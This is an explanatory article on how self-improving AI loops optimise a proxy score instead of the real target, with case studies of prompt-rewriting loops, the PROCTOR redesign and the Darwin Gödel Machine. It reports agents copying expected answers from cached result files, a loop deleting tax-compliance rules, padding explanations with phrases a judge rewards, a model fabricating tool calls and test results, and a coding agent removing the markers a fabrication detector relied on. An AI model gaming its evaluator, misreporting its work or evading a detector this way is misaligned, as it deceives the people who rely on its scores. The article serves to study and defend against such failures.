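# Specification failure in self-improving systems: how a loop can look successful while optimising the wrong target

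## What a self-improving loop is, and how it can fail without an error

A self-improving system is software that helps to make its own next version. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that would design more capable machines, but for decades the idea worked only in narrow settings. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changed that because they can write instructions and code. A program built around such a model can draft a change to itself, test the result, keep the change if the test score goes up, and start again. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collects 1,250 papers on self-improving systems from 2024 to 2026, about three quarters of them from 2026.

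If the test score does not measure what the designers want, the system can keep reporting progress while the real result stalls or gets worse. The system raises no error, because every step runs as written.

### The loop and its parts

Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest form of a self-improving loop in *who evaluates the evaluator*. An agent (a language model that uses tools to work through a task in steps) edits its own code, runs a test suite, keeps the version that passes more tests, and repeats.

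*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a system that improves at detecting faked medical scans while its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay frozen. Only the notes and image-analysis tools around the model can change. Each round starts with 40 fresh images whose correct labels the researchers know. The detector classifies them, examines its mistakes and proposes changes, such as a note on what to look for in a certain kind of scan. This makes it the *proposer*, the part of a loop that generates changes. Scoring code then counts the system's correct answers with and without the proposed change. To pass the *gate*, the rule for accepting changes, a change must not lower the count on the 40 images and may lower it by at most one on 100 further images used only for this check. Changes that pass stay in the system for the next round. Over 20 rounds, the strongest of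 49 configurations raised average accuracy on four test sets from 75.0 to 84.4 percent.

A round has five steps: propose a change, run the changed system, score it, accept or reject the change, and carry the result into the next round. The acceptance rule varies between systems. Chen and Feng's rule accepts a change that leaves the score the same, while stricter rules require a higher score.

A self-improving loop carries changes forward from one task to the next, unlike a chatbot that rereads its draft and corrects it. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a pair, (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around the model (its prompts, memory, tools and control logic). Self-improvement changes θ or Σ, and the change remains after the task ends, whereas correcting a draft changes only the working state of that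 task, which is then lost.

The *harness* is the code that runs the system, collects its outputs and computes the score. (Some authors, Chen and colleagues among them, use the word for the whole scaffold.)

### What a loop may change

The smallest thing a loop can rewrite is a prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for users of a supercomputing centre. The assistant's loop revises diagnostic rules, stored knowledge and the instructions of a *judge model*, a language model that grades outputs. Other loops, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, rewrite the agent's program code.

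Changing the weights takes longer and costs more than changing the scaffold, and Ren and colleagues note that scaffold changes are usually easier to undo. In one family of methods, which Chen and colleagues classify as self-play, a model sets itself problems at the edge of its ability and trains on its attempts to solve them. *SIA* (2026) updates both the scaffold and the weights.

A loop can also work on a training recipe, the code and settings that produce a model. The best-known example is autoresearch, a small program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It tests each change with a five-minute training job, according to AlphaSignal's *When AI agents learn to engineer themselves* (2026). If the metric improves, it saves the change in Git, a version-control system; otherwise it resets to the last good state. Anthropic tests each new Claude model with a similar exercise. The model must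 speed up code that trains a small AI system, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Robots are the hardest case, since checking a physical skill is slow, noisy and expensive. Chen and colleagues list robots that use a vision-language model to criticise and replan their own behaviour, and others that practise and learn from failed attempts.

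Nearly all the systems in the survey improve against a fixed, external evaluator, and people audit the outcomes. Loops that also rewrite their own evaluator are rarer. Iacob and colleagues built one in which a new evaluator can replace the current one only at set checkpoints, and only if it does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers.

AI development itself is so far only partly a self-improving loop. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) reports that agents write code, run experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had found and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's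 gain. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey*, conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but find no demonstration yet of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### Target and proxy score

The *target* is what the designers want the system to become better at, and they can seldom compute it. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) formalise the difficulty in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. If p is the current version, q the proposed one, and J the true performance, the change is an improvement when J(q) > J(p). But J may depend on everything the program will ever do, whereas a gate has to halt and either accept or reject the change.

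The loop therefore computes a *proxy score*, S, instead. A simple gate accepts q when S(q) > S(p), and the designers hope that J rises too. If S and J diverge so far that raising S no longer helps raise J, the loop has a *specification failure*.

The *evaluator* is everything that produces S: the test items, labels, scoring code and often a judge model. Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability. Proof checkers come first, because a sound one cannot accept an invalid proof. Running code against tests comes next, then judge models, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. They observe that loops have improved most where the evaluator ranks high, though they call this a pattern rather than a measured law.

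The choice of test matters even when both options are respectable. Iacob and colleagues point to two coding benchmarks from 2026 that rank the same rivals in opposite order. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out ahead on DeepSWE, whose tasks models cannot have memorised, while Claude came out ahead on FrontierCode, which tests whether a project could merge the code as well as whether it passes. A loop that selected on one benchmark would count some changes as progress even though they would lower its score on the other.

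A higher score can also be genuine but reflect faster search rather than a new ability. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, compared two ways of repairing small logic programs. One tried candidates blindly, and the other used each failed check to rule out further candidates. On the largest task set, the blind method needed 1,094 checks on average and the guided one about 10, but both could repair the same 2,187 programs. On a benchmark that capped the number of checks at 35, the guided method would have repaired every program and looked far more capable, although it was only quicker at finding repairs that the blind method could also find.

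### Where the gap comes from

Sometimes the score measures the wrong thing. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an agent that ran in production for six weeks and 61 cycles. The agent judged its own work by a standard that rewarded analysis, and every cycle evaluated under that standard passed while real-world outcomes stagnated. The behaviour reversed when the operators changed the standard to those outcomes and had a separate process enforce it. This was a single deployment without a control, and Park and Choi present it as motivation, not as proof of cause.

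In other cases the designers choose a sensible quantity, but the harness measures it wrongly. Chen and Feng meant to measure the accuracy of their scan detector, but the scoring code passed two arguments in the wrong order, a five-character mistake, so the runs with and without a proposed change always tied. Their gate accepts ties, so it passed every proposal for a day, and nothing reported a fault.

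The tests may also cover too little, so a program can pass all of them and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Time limits reduce coverage further. Moser and colleagues prove that a chain of updates can raise a time-limited score at every step while the true score falls.

These faults need different repairs. Correcting the scoring code fixes a harness fault, and adding tests improves coverage, but neither helps if the quantity itself is wrong. The faults can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent working on AdderBoard, a task that rewards models with fewer parameters. Progress had stalled at 6 parameters. The next session "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes by rewriting four weights as constants in the program, where the counting rule missed them. A stricter count gave 5, so the model had improved by one parameter, although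 the score showed an improvement of five. One could blame the counting code, or say that the rule never captured what its designers meant by a small model.

### An invented example: the help desk

The following invented case shows how these parts interact. A company runs an assistant that answers customer requests, and a loop rewrites the assistant's instructions. The target is solved problems. The proxy score is the percentage of tickets closed, which the ticket system counts automatically.

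| Round | Change to the instructions | Tickets closed | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting version | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | Ask for the exact error message first | 68% | 60% |
| 3 | Send a help page; close when the customer says thanks | 75% | 61% |
| 4 | Close after one day without a reply | 83% | 54% |
| 5 | Close after the first answer | 90% | 45% |

The log of this run records the text of each change, the third column of the table, the gate's decisions and an error count of zero. The score rises by seven or eight points every time. The log doesn't include the last column because nobody asked the customers.

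If every solved problem also ends as a closed ticket, then 5 tickets in 100 were closed in round 1 with the problem unsolved. By round 5 this had risen to 45 in 100, half of all the tickets the assistant closed, and the company was worse off than before the loop started. The early gains were real, though, because asking for the error message did help customers. A manager who spot-checked the assistant after round 2 would have found good reason to trust the loop.

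The version from round 3 is the best, but nothing marks it as the best, and the loop will not return to it. Dropping the one-day rule would help more customers but close fewer tickets, so the gate would reject that change if the proposer suggested it. Customers who write again open new tickets, which the assistant also closes. A held-out test, made of tickets that the proposer cannot see, would not help if it also counted closures.

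The supercomputing assistant in *AskALCF* has stronger protection. Its developers compare each change with a fixed set of expert judgements and promote it only if the cases it was meant to fix improve and a set of control cases stays stable. Human reviewers make the final decision on anything that reaches users.

### A crash and a wrong target

A crash is the easier failure to deal with. If a proposed change contains a syntax error, for example, the program stops and the harness records the error. The loop then either halts or discards the candidate, so no later change builds on it.

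A loop with the wrong target keeps running, produces valid numbers and reports progress. The failure is *silent* because it raises no error. Each accepted change also becomes the starting point for the next round, which makes the damage different in kind from that of a bad measurement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) distinguishes a biased evaluator used once, which produces a wrong number, from the same evaluator inside a loop, which steers round after round in the wrong direction. These errors need not cancel out over many rounds, because among candidates of equal real quality the gate favours whichever one the evaluator overrates most. Repairing the evaluator later corrects only later decisions, and the changes it has already let through stay in the system until someone removes them.

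A loop can detect some faults from its own records. Chen and colleagues note that a shrinking variety of outputs, for example, shows up in quantities that a loop already tracks. They argue that an objective no longer worth pursuing does not show up this way, because recognising it requires criteria from outside the loop. The help-desk log supports their argument. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) adds that nothing in an improvement loop tests whether the program would detect a failure, so selection on the score will not reliably produce that ability.

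### Goodhart's law and earlier work on reward hacking

The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

Builders of self-improving programs met the problem as early as the 1980s, when Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO rewrote its own problem-solving rules. As Ren and colleagues recount, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules by hand, so the evaluator was in effect a person.

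Most later work before 2025 concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Park and Choi review the history of this work. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues named *reward hacking* as a core accident risk. It occurs when an easy solution satisfies the written objective but defeats its purpose. Krakovna and colleagues catalogued many examples in 2020 under the name specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues defined reward hacking formally in 2022. Under their definition, a proxy is safe from hacking only if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, which is a demanding condition for any practical score. The same year Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited flawed rewards more effectively, and that true reward fell sharply beyond a certain level of capability. In 2023 Gao and colleagues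 measured how true quality declines when optimisation against a learned reward goes too far.

The term keeps its meaning in the newer loops. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, applies it to an agent that improves an easily computed proxy metric while the true objective stays the same or gets worse. This definition doesn't require intent. A proposer that edited the help-desk instructions at random would eventually try closing tickets after a day of silence, and the gate would keep the change.

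## A prompt-rewriting loop that promoted a broken prompt

Some developers already let a loop rewrite their prompts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes one such method, GEPA. One model performs tasks under a system prompt. Another model reads the prompt, the answers and their scores, then writes a revised prompt. If the revision raises the average score on the same small batch of tasks, GEPA scores it on a separate validation set and adds it to a pool, from which later rounds pick prompts to revise. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score. Anyone could read the prompts along the way, but the method does not require it.

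*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) draws on experience with prompt-rewriting loops that ran in production for months on contract analysis, compliance review and code quality. A judge model supplied much of the score. Wahi counts eleven ways the evaluation failed, in four classes: biased judges, faulty scoring code, wrong labels and reward hacking. In one case, the winning prompt no longer contained a scoring rubric.

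### How a constant rating won

That loop was rewriting the judge's prompt. The judge rated software packages from 1 to 5 on qualities such as robustness, and its scores were too high. It gave a 4 for robustness to a service that kept allocating memory without ever releasing it, which eventually crashes the program. A human expert gave the service a 1. Another package had production passwords written into its code and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it a 4 and praised the error handling as defensive.

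The designers wanted a judge that rates code as an expert would. Their proxy score was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's rating and the reference rating, so lower was better.

In an early prototype, the proposer returned a judge prompt in which a bracketed placeholder, "...Core Rubrics...", replaced the entire rubric. Language models often abbreviate unchanged passages when they reproduce a long document, which may be what happened here. Without the rubric, the judge answered in loose prose. The harness expected JSON, a text format with named fields, so it could not extract any ratings. It caught the parsing errors and filled in a rating of 3 for every quality. The mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the gate promoted the broken prompt over all its working competitors. A person found the fault in an audit.

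The harness had discarded the errors silently, which is the habit that the judge had praised as defensive.

A constant 3 can win because a five-point scale puts it within two points of every possible rating, and because the judge's mistakes all leaned the same way. An invented example with five packages shows the arithmetic:

| Package | Expert | Generous judge | Constant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
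| B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Mean error | | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The generous judge is more useful than the constant, even though a gate that compares mean errors selects the constant. The judge puts the packages in nearly the right order, and subtracting one point from each of its ratings would cut its error to 0.2. The constant can't be repaired this way because it contains no information about the packages.

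For a constant rating, the mean error measures only how widely the experts' ratings spread around that constant. Calculating this figure beforehand would have shown that 0.92 was no achievement. Raw agreement, the share of exact matches, has a similar weakness. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judge models and found that raw agreement on one common benchmark overstated agreement beyond chance by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is exactly zero for a constant rating, so it would have exposed the broken prompt. But it would still have given a low score to the generous judge in the table, which never matches the experts' rating exactly. Crediting that judge would require a measure of whether its ratings rise and fall with the experts' ratings.

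The simplest repair is to stop inventing ratings. In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for analysing the security of mobile networks, the harness retries an unreadable judgement up to three times, then flags it and leaves it out of the average. Under that rule, the placeholder prompt would have ended with no score. Inside a loop, though, the gate also has to check how many cases are missing, because a prompt that produces unreadable output mainly on hard cases gets a higher average when those cases are left out.

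### Correct answers that scored zero

The same system also failed on a prompt that worked. One proposed change asked the contract-reviewing agent for a list of findings instead of a single JSON object. The agent returned the list as valid JSON, with correct classifications. The scoring script was written to handle an object, so it called a function that lists do not have and crashed. Depending on how the harness handled the crash, either the whole run halted or the change scored 0 percent and the loop rolled it back.

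Garware and Zisad (2026), in *When the Ruler is Broken*, measured a fault of this kind on a small model that classifies security logs. The parser looked for a field called THREAT_TYPE, but the model wrote "Threat Type", so the parser counted all 50 answers as wrong without raising an error. A more tolerant parser marked 76 percent of the same answers correct. Both parsers could read the name of the severity field, and accuracy on that field stayed at 58 percent, which is good evidence that the parser caused the difference.

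The problem also affects larger projects. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight published cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. One benchmark cut off each response at the first line break, which one model produced before giving any answer. Correcting the settings raised that model's score by 85.9 points.

Some of the scoring rules in Wahi's loops ran without errors but still rejected good work. One rule compared the contract passage an agent quoted with a reference passage. It divided the number of different words they shared by the number that appeared in either, and failed any answer that scored below 0.5. If no word repeats, an agent that quotes only the 12 operative words of a 30-word reference passage scores 0.4 and fails, although a human reviewer might well quote the same 12.

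In a loop, a false zero leads to a good change being rejected and the current version being kept. It also pushes later proposals towards whatever format the scorer accepts. A false gain is worse because it installs a bad version.

### Deleted rules, boilerplate and cached answers

A wrong label led one loop to damage a working agent. An upstream program turned reviewers' feedback into the reference answers for test contracts. It searched each record for a certain string and marked the clause compliant if the string was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction requires. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but the judge followed the inverted label and counted a false alarm. To fix this, the loop deleted the tax-compliance rules from the agent's prompt, and agreement with the labels improved.

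In the next incident the labels were sound, but the judge that graded how well an agent explained its findings was flawed. It relied heavily on stock phrases. It had failed an agent that correctly objected to a revenue target in a services agreement, because the explanation lacked the expected phrase and approached the defect from a different angle than the reference. The loop satisfied the judge by adding a rigid preamble to every explanation, packed with the vocabulary the judge rewarded. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent, while the agent's precision in identifying defects did not change. Other judge models have a related weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that phrases which merely open a line of reasoning can draw a favourable verdict, and usually mislead judges more than meaningless symbols do.

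The largest false scores came from agents that read the answers. In early runs, the agents had file tools, and their working folders still held result files from previous evaluations. An agent that found a task ambiguous would list the folder, open a results file and copy the expected answer for the current case. On six suites, every such run reported a perfect score. The clean runs used the same prompts without file tools or cached files.

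| Suite | Cases | Passed with answers in reach | Passed in a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial contract analysis | 47 | 47 | 32 (68.1%) |
| Scope misclassification | 17 | 17 | 6 (35.3%) |
| Deliverables language | 17 | 17 | 12 (70.6%) |
| Template completeness | 18 | 18 | 15 (83.3%) |
| Co-employment risk | 19 | 19 | 15 (78.9%) |
| Policy placement | 9 | 9 | 8 (88.9%) |

An authoring mistake exposed the copying. One of the 47 contract cases wrongly required the agent to flag a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. The agents had done so, even though no honest reading of the contract would lead to that answer.

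A person who read the prompts could have caught several of these failures, since a placeholder or a paragraph of stock phrases is easy to spot. Biddulph and Carroll tested this idea under controlled conditions by running GEPA on three tasks with deliberately flawed scores. One score rewarded a model for agreeing with a user's delusions, but only if the user's history showed uncritical trust in AI. As the proxy score rose, the true score generally fell, and the prompts that caused frequent reward hacking usually described the hack in plain words. When another model removed those passages, the proxy score dropped and the true score recovered.

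The result is encouraging, but most of the experiments explicitly asked for exploits because the models that wrote the prompts seemed reluctant to propose them unasked. Asking probably made the wording more candid. In rare cases a prompt still induced the trick indirectly. Reading the final prompt would not have revealed the missing tax rules. Someone would have had to compare it with an earlier version and know why the rules were there.

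### Six rounds of work on the judge

The developers spent six rounds trying to fix this by improving the code-quality judge. They tested each version on 54 repositories and counted how often its rating exactly matched the reference.

| Round | Judge prompt | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, against leniency | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
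| 3 | Cap on the rating for backend memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Cap on the rating for leaks in interface code | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the rating | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Rounds 2 to 5 changed the rubric's criteria and achieved nothing. Round 6 kept the rubric unchanged but swapped the order of two output fields, so that the judge had to write its rationale before its rating.

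The proposed explanation relies on the fact that language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. If the rating comes first, the model writes a number before any analysis, and the rationale then tends to justify that number. If the rationale comes first, the rating can draw on it. A model may give little weight to an instruction in a rubric, but it cannot base a rating on a rationale it has not yet written. The verification steps added in round 4 may have had little effect because the output format still put the rating first.

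The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The improvement over the original rubric amounts to three repositories, each round ran only once, and all the models came from one family. Human experts had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories. A model calibrated against those experts rated the other 39, so much of the table measures agreement between models.

Other studies disagree about whether a judge should write its analysis before or after its score. *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that writing the analysis first gave better results on 85 percent of its metrics. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports closer agreement with human annotators when the score came first. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both orders on medical and scientific questions, along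 with a judge that gave no explanation. Putting the verdict before the critique gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings. They suggest that a weaker judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it to the wrong verdict. Developers therefore have to test the order on their own judge and task.

The calibration work also ran into the problem it was meant to solve. One judge prompt reached exact agreement on 12 of the 15 repositories used for tuning (80 percent), but on only 28 of all 54 (51.9 percent). That leaves about 16 matches among the 39 repositories not used for tuning.

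### Taking the last word away from the judge

Since the judge would not improve much, the redesigned loop, called PROCTOR, gives it less authority. An orchestrator program runs the tests, has all the tools and applies the changes. A critic model diagnoses failures, an optimiser model drafts changes to the prompt, and a teacher model grades the drafts. None of these models can open a file or edit the prompt, and each receives only the text the orchestrator sends.

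The agent under test runs in an isolated sandbox with no cached results or file tools. This kept it from reaching the answers but also broke some legitimate runs. Four cases timed out because the prompt required the agent to read a reference file it could no longer open. Adding a correction at the end of the relevant section fixed two of them. Nearly the same correction fixed all four when it was placed above the original instruction and marked as taking priority. Loops that keep appending rules to a prompt can have the same problem, because a new rule does not reliably override an earlier one.

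Every draft first goes through checks written in ordinary code. They reject a change that adds more than one example or edits more than two instructions (five if the critic has called for restructuring). They reject text that tells the agent to read files, search or run commands. They also reject a change that stops the prompt from parsing or alters its declared output format. The format check would have stopped the switch to a list of findings. The teacher cannot overrule these rejections.

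The teacher then considers questions that code cannot answer, chiefly whether a new rule would hold on unseen cases. For example, a limit on contract terms is legitimate if it comes from a professional standard, but the same wording is memorisation if the optimiser inferred the number from three failed test cases. Finally, the orchestrator reruns the test suite and reverts the change if the pass rate has dropped. It also tracks the pass rate on held-out cases. Each suite includes one deliberately unpassable case, so a perfect score triggers an audit.

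The checks that need little compute come first because running the test suite uses so many tokens. In a run on 100 cases, the test suite used about 45 million tokens, compared with about 15,000 for the critic, optimiser and teacher combined.

Over roughly fifty iterations on ten suites, the log records 13 rejections or reversions:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
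| Change told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many new examples | 2 |
| Placeholder in place of the rubric | 1 |
| Agent passed the unpassable case | 1 |

The total overstates what the new checks achieved. The placeholder entry refers to the incident that a person caught in an audit. The two rejections for excess examples happened because the design contradicted itself. The models' instructions allowed three new examples per turn, but the code rejected more than one. The six reversions are the most informative entries. Each time, the mechanical checks and the teacher had both approved a change that made the agent worse, and the harm was found only by running the changed prompt. On one suite, the pass rate dropped from 88.9 to 33.3 percent.

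### Faults that the new checks miss

Rerunning the tests helps only if the tests are correct. If the label on the tax case were still inverted, deleting the tax rules would raise the pass rate. The deletion could fit within the edit limit and leave the output format unchanged, and held-out cases from the same faulty source could contain the same error. The teacher might reject the deletion, but it is a language model and might also be persuaded by text that another model wrote to get the change approved.

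The stock-phrase trick can get past held-out tests in a similar way, because a preamble that raises the judge's scores on the training cases will raise them on the held-out cases too. Wahi points out that new test cases can reveal memorisation, but not a shortcut that works on the judge everywhere. Catching such a shortcut takes a second measure that does not depend on the same judge, such as the precision figure that stayed flat while the reasoning score more than tripled.

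The mechanical checks have narrower gaps. Replacing a whole rubric with a placeholder counts as a single edit, so a limit on the number of edits does not limit how much text changes. Small edits can also add up to a large change over several rounds. The scan for forbidden instructions catches only known phrasings. When the teacher rejects a draft, the optimiser can use the earlier objections to revise it up to three times, so a draft that passes on the third attempt may be better or may just be more acceptable to the teacher.

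The design has no mechanical fix for two of the judge's faults: failing a correct explanation because of its wording, and ranking harms in the wrong order, as when it failed an agent for reporting an illegal 36-month contract term instead of a stray semicolon. Wahi proposes splitting the judge into four roles: one gathers facts, one argues for the work, one argues against it, and one decides. Nobody has yet tested the full arrangement on the 54 repositories.

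The test suites ranged from 9 to 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20. On the smallest, a single case moves the pass rate by 11 percentage points. Each pass rate comes from one run, and repeating an unchanged run typically moved the result by up to one case, so a small gain on a short suite may be noise. This matters less for the large failures, such as a jump from 32 to 47 passes or a deleted tax rule, because identifying them does not require precise measurement.

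The best evidence that the redesigned loop produces real improvement comes from the 100-case suite, where the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain consists of only two cases, so its similarity to the training gain offers little reassurance. The systems run on private infrastructure, so outside researchers can rebuild the design but cannot check these numbers.

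## The Darwin Gödel Machine: a coding agent that rewrites its own code

PROCTOR's loop can edit an agent's prompt but not the program around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits that program, including the parts the agent will use to make the next edit. Half of its name comes from the Gödel machine, an older, purely theoretical design.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a proof searcher. It also contains axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code, the environment and a utility function, which is typically the machine's expected total reward over the rest of its life. The searcher generates pairs of candidate rewrites and proofs. When it proves that making a rewrite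 now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace even the proof searcher.

This test is stricter than it looks because the utility of waiting includes any better rewrite the machine might find by leaving its code alone and continuing to search. If a rewrite provably beats waiting, there is no reason to wait for another one.

A Gödel machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove with its axioms, time and memory, and its proofs cover only the utility function as written. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for a program built around a language model. A new testing tool, for example, may help or confuse an agent depending on the task and the model's training. The researchers' system therefore changes the agent first and then tests it on a coding benchmark.

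### One iteration

DGM starts with a simple agent made up of a language model with frozen weights, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Every later agent descends from this one, and DGM keeps the working ones in an archive.

An iteration begins with the choice of a parent. An agent that solves a fraction α of its benchmark tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

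w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

DGM picks parents at random in proportion to these weights, excluding any agent with a perfect score. The first factor gives more weight to agents with high scores, and the second gives more weight to agents with few working children. A childless agent that solves half of its tasks has a weight of 0.5, while a childless agent that solves a fifth has a weight of about 0.047. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent.

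A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the log of a task the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement, worded like a feature request. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces the child. o1 is also given the benchmark's private tests for the failed task, so answers could in principle leak into the agent's code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of this.

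DGM tests each child agent on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40 percent of these tasks and ranks among the top two agents moves on to a set of 200 tasks. A child joins the archive if it compiles and can still edit a codebase.

This gate is looser than the ones in the earlier cases, because a child that scores worse than its parent still gets in. The score matters later, when DGM samples parents and when the researchers pick the best agent. Letting in weaker agents seems to help. In the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's. The full system reached 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 23.0 percent for a version that kept only its latest working agent and 39.7 percent for one that always modified the top scorer.

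### How much the agents improved

In SWE-bench tasks, an agent must fix reported problems in open-source Python projects, while Polyglot tasks cover several programming languages. After 80 iterations on each, the share of solved tasks rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full Polyglot benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000. A human developer might have made most of the useful changes. For example, the agents learned to replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best.

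Coding agents have since scored much higher. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports a best result of 95.0 percent on the same version of SWE-bench. But DGM's gains came from the scaffold alone, since the model stayed the same.

The evidence that the gains generalise is mixed. On the 50 Polyglot tasks that the loop used, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent, but nearly a third of that gain disappeared on the full benchmark. Some shrinkage is normal when a search picks the best of many noisy scores. However, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the starting agent.

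The agent that evolved on Polyglot transferred less well, beating the starting agent on SWE-bench by only 4.5 points. DGM had tested it with OpenAI's o3-mini. When each of two Claude models replaced o3-mini, the improvement on Polyglot was just over one point (from 32.0 to 33.3 percent and from 35.6 to 36.8). Much of what the loop found on Polyglot seems to have suited o3-mini in particular, although Zhang and colleagues count these results as generalisation across models.

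### Fabricated tool use and the missing markers

In these runs, a task counted as solved if the agent's solution passed the benchmark's own tests. In another run, described in an appendix to the paper, the score depended on a log that the agent's own code produced.

The experiment began with a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered the agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes stopped calling tools and wrote text that imitated a tool call and its output. In one log, it reported running six tests on part of Django, a web framework, in 0.001 seconds and explained what each test had verified, but it had not run any of them. An agent that does this can conclude that a faulty fix works.

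To test whether DGM could remove the fault, the researchers needed to detect it automatically. They had the agent's code add special markers to its log whenever it actually used a tool. A model that imitates a tool call may copy the markers too, so a marker in the model's own text indicated a fabricated call.

Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without fabricated calls. It could earn up to one more for using real tools every time the program called the model, but only if the log had no fabricated calls. The proxy score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the functions.

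The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 114, two modifications away from the starting agent, scored a perfect 2.0. In the second modification, it had deleted the lines that wrote the markers, despite instructions not to change them, and added lines that recorded the same tool calls under different labels. The detector was looking for markers that no longer existed, so it found no fabrication even though the underlying problem remained.

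A programmer skimming the change could easily take it for tidying up, since the new code includes a comment about using a "structured format instead of text markers". The edit alone doesn't show whether the model was trying to evade the check, but the loop would have rewarded the change either way.

Hiding the checking functions had protected only part of the evaluator. The functions relied on markers written by code that the agent could edit, so the agent could change its score without changing the functions. Protecting an evaluator from the loop therefore also means protecting the records that the evaluator reads.

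The paper reports that the researchers observed the hack, but not which check caught it. They were monitoring scores and code changes, and a perfect score after two modifications would have been a good reason to look closer. DGM's archive records every agent's parent and the exact lines that changed, so the researchers could easily trace the score to one edit and publish that edit.

The archive still contained agent 96, which had the second-highest score, 1.67, and had not tampered with the markers. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool output when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues say that agent 96 solved the problem to some extent. A loop that kept only its highest scorer would have discarded this agent. However, the record of agent 114's changes was useful only after someone suspected that agent.

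### EURISKO and the rule that claimed credit

Lenat had run into a very similar problem with EURISKO four decades earlier. According to his own account, *EURISKO* (1983), each of the program's rules, called heuristics, had a Worth score of up to 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been. The program also recorded which heuristic or person had created each new concept. Other things being equal, heuristics with higher Worth took priority.

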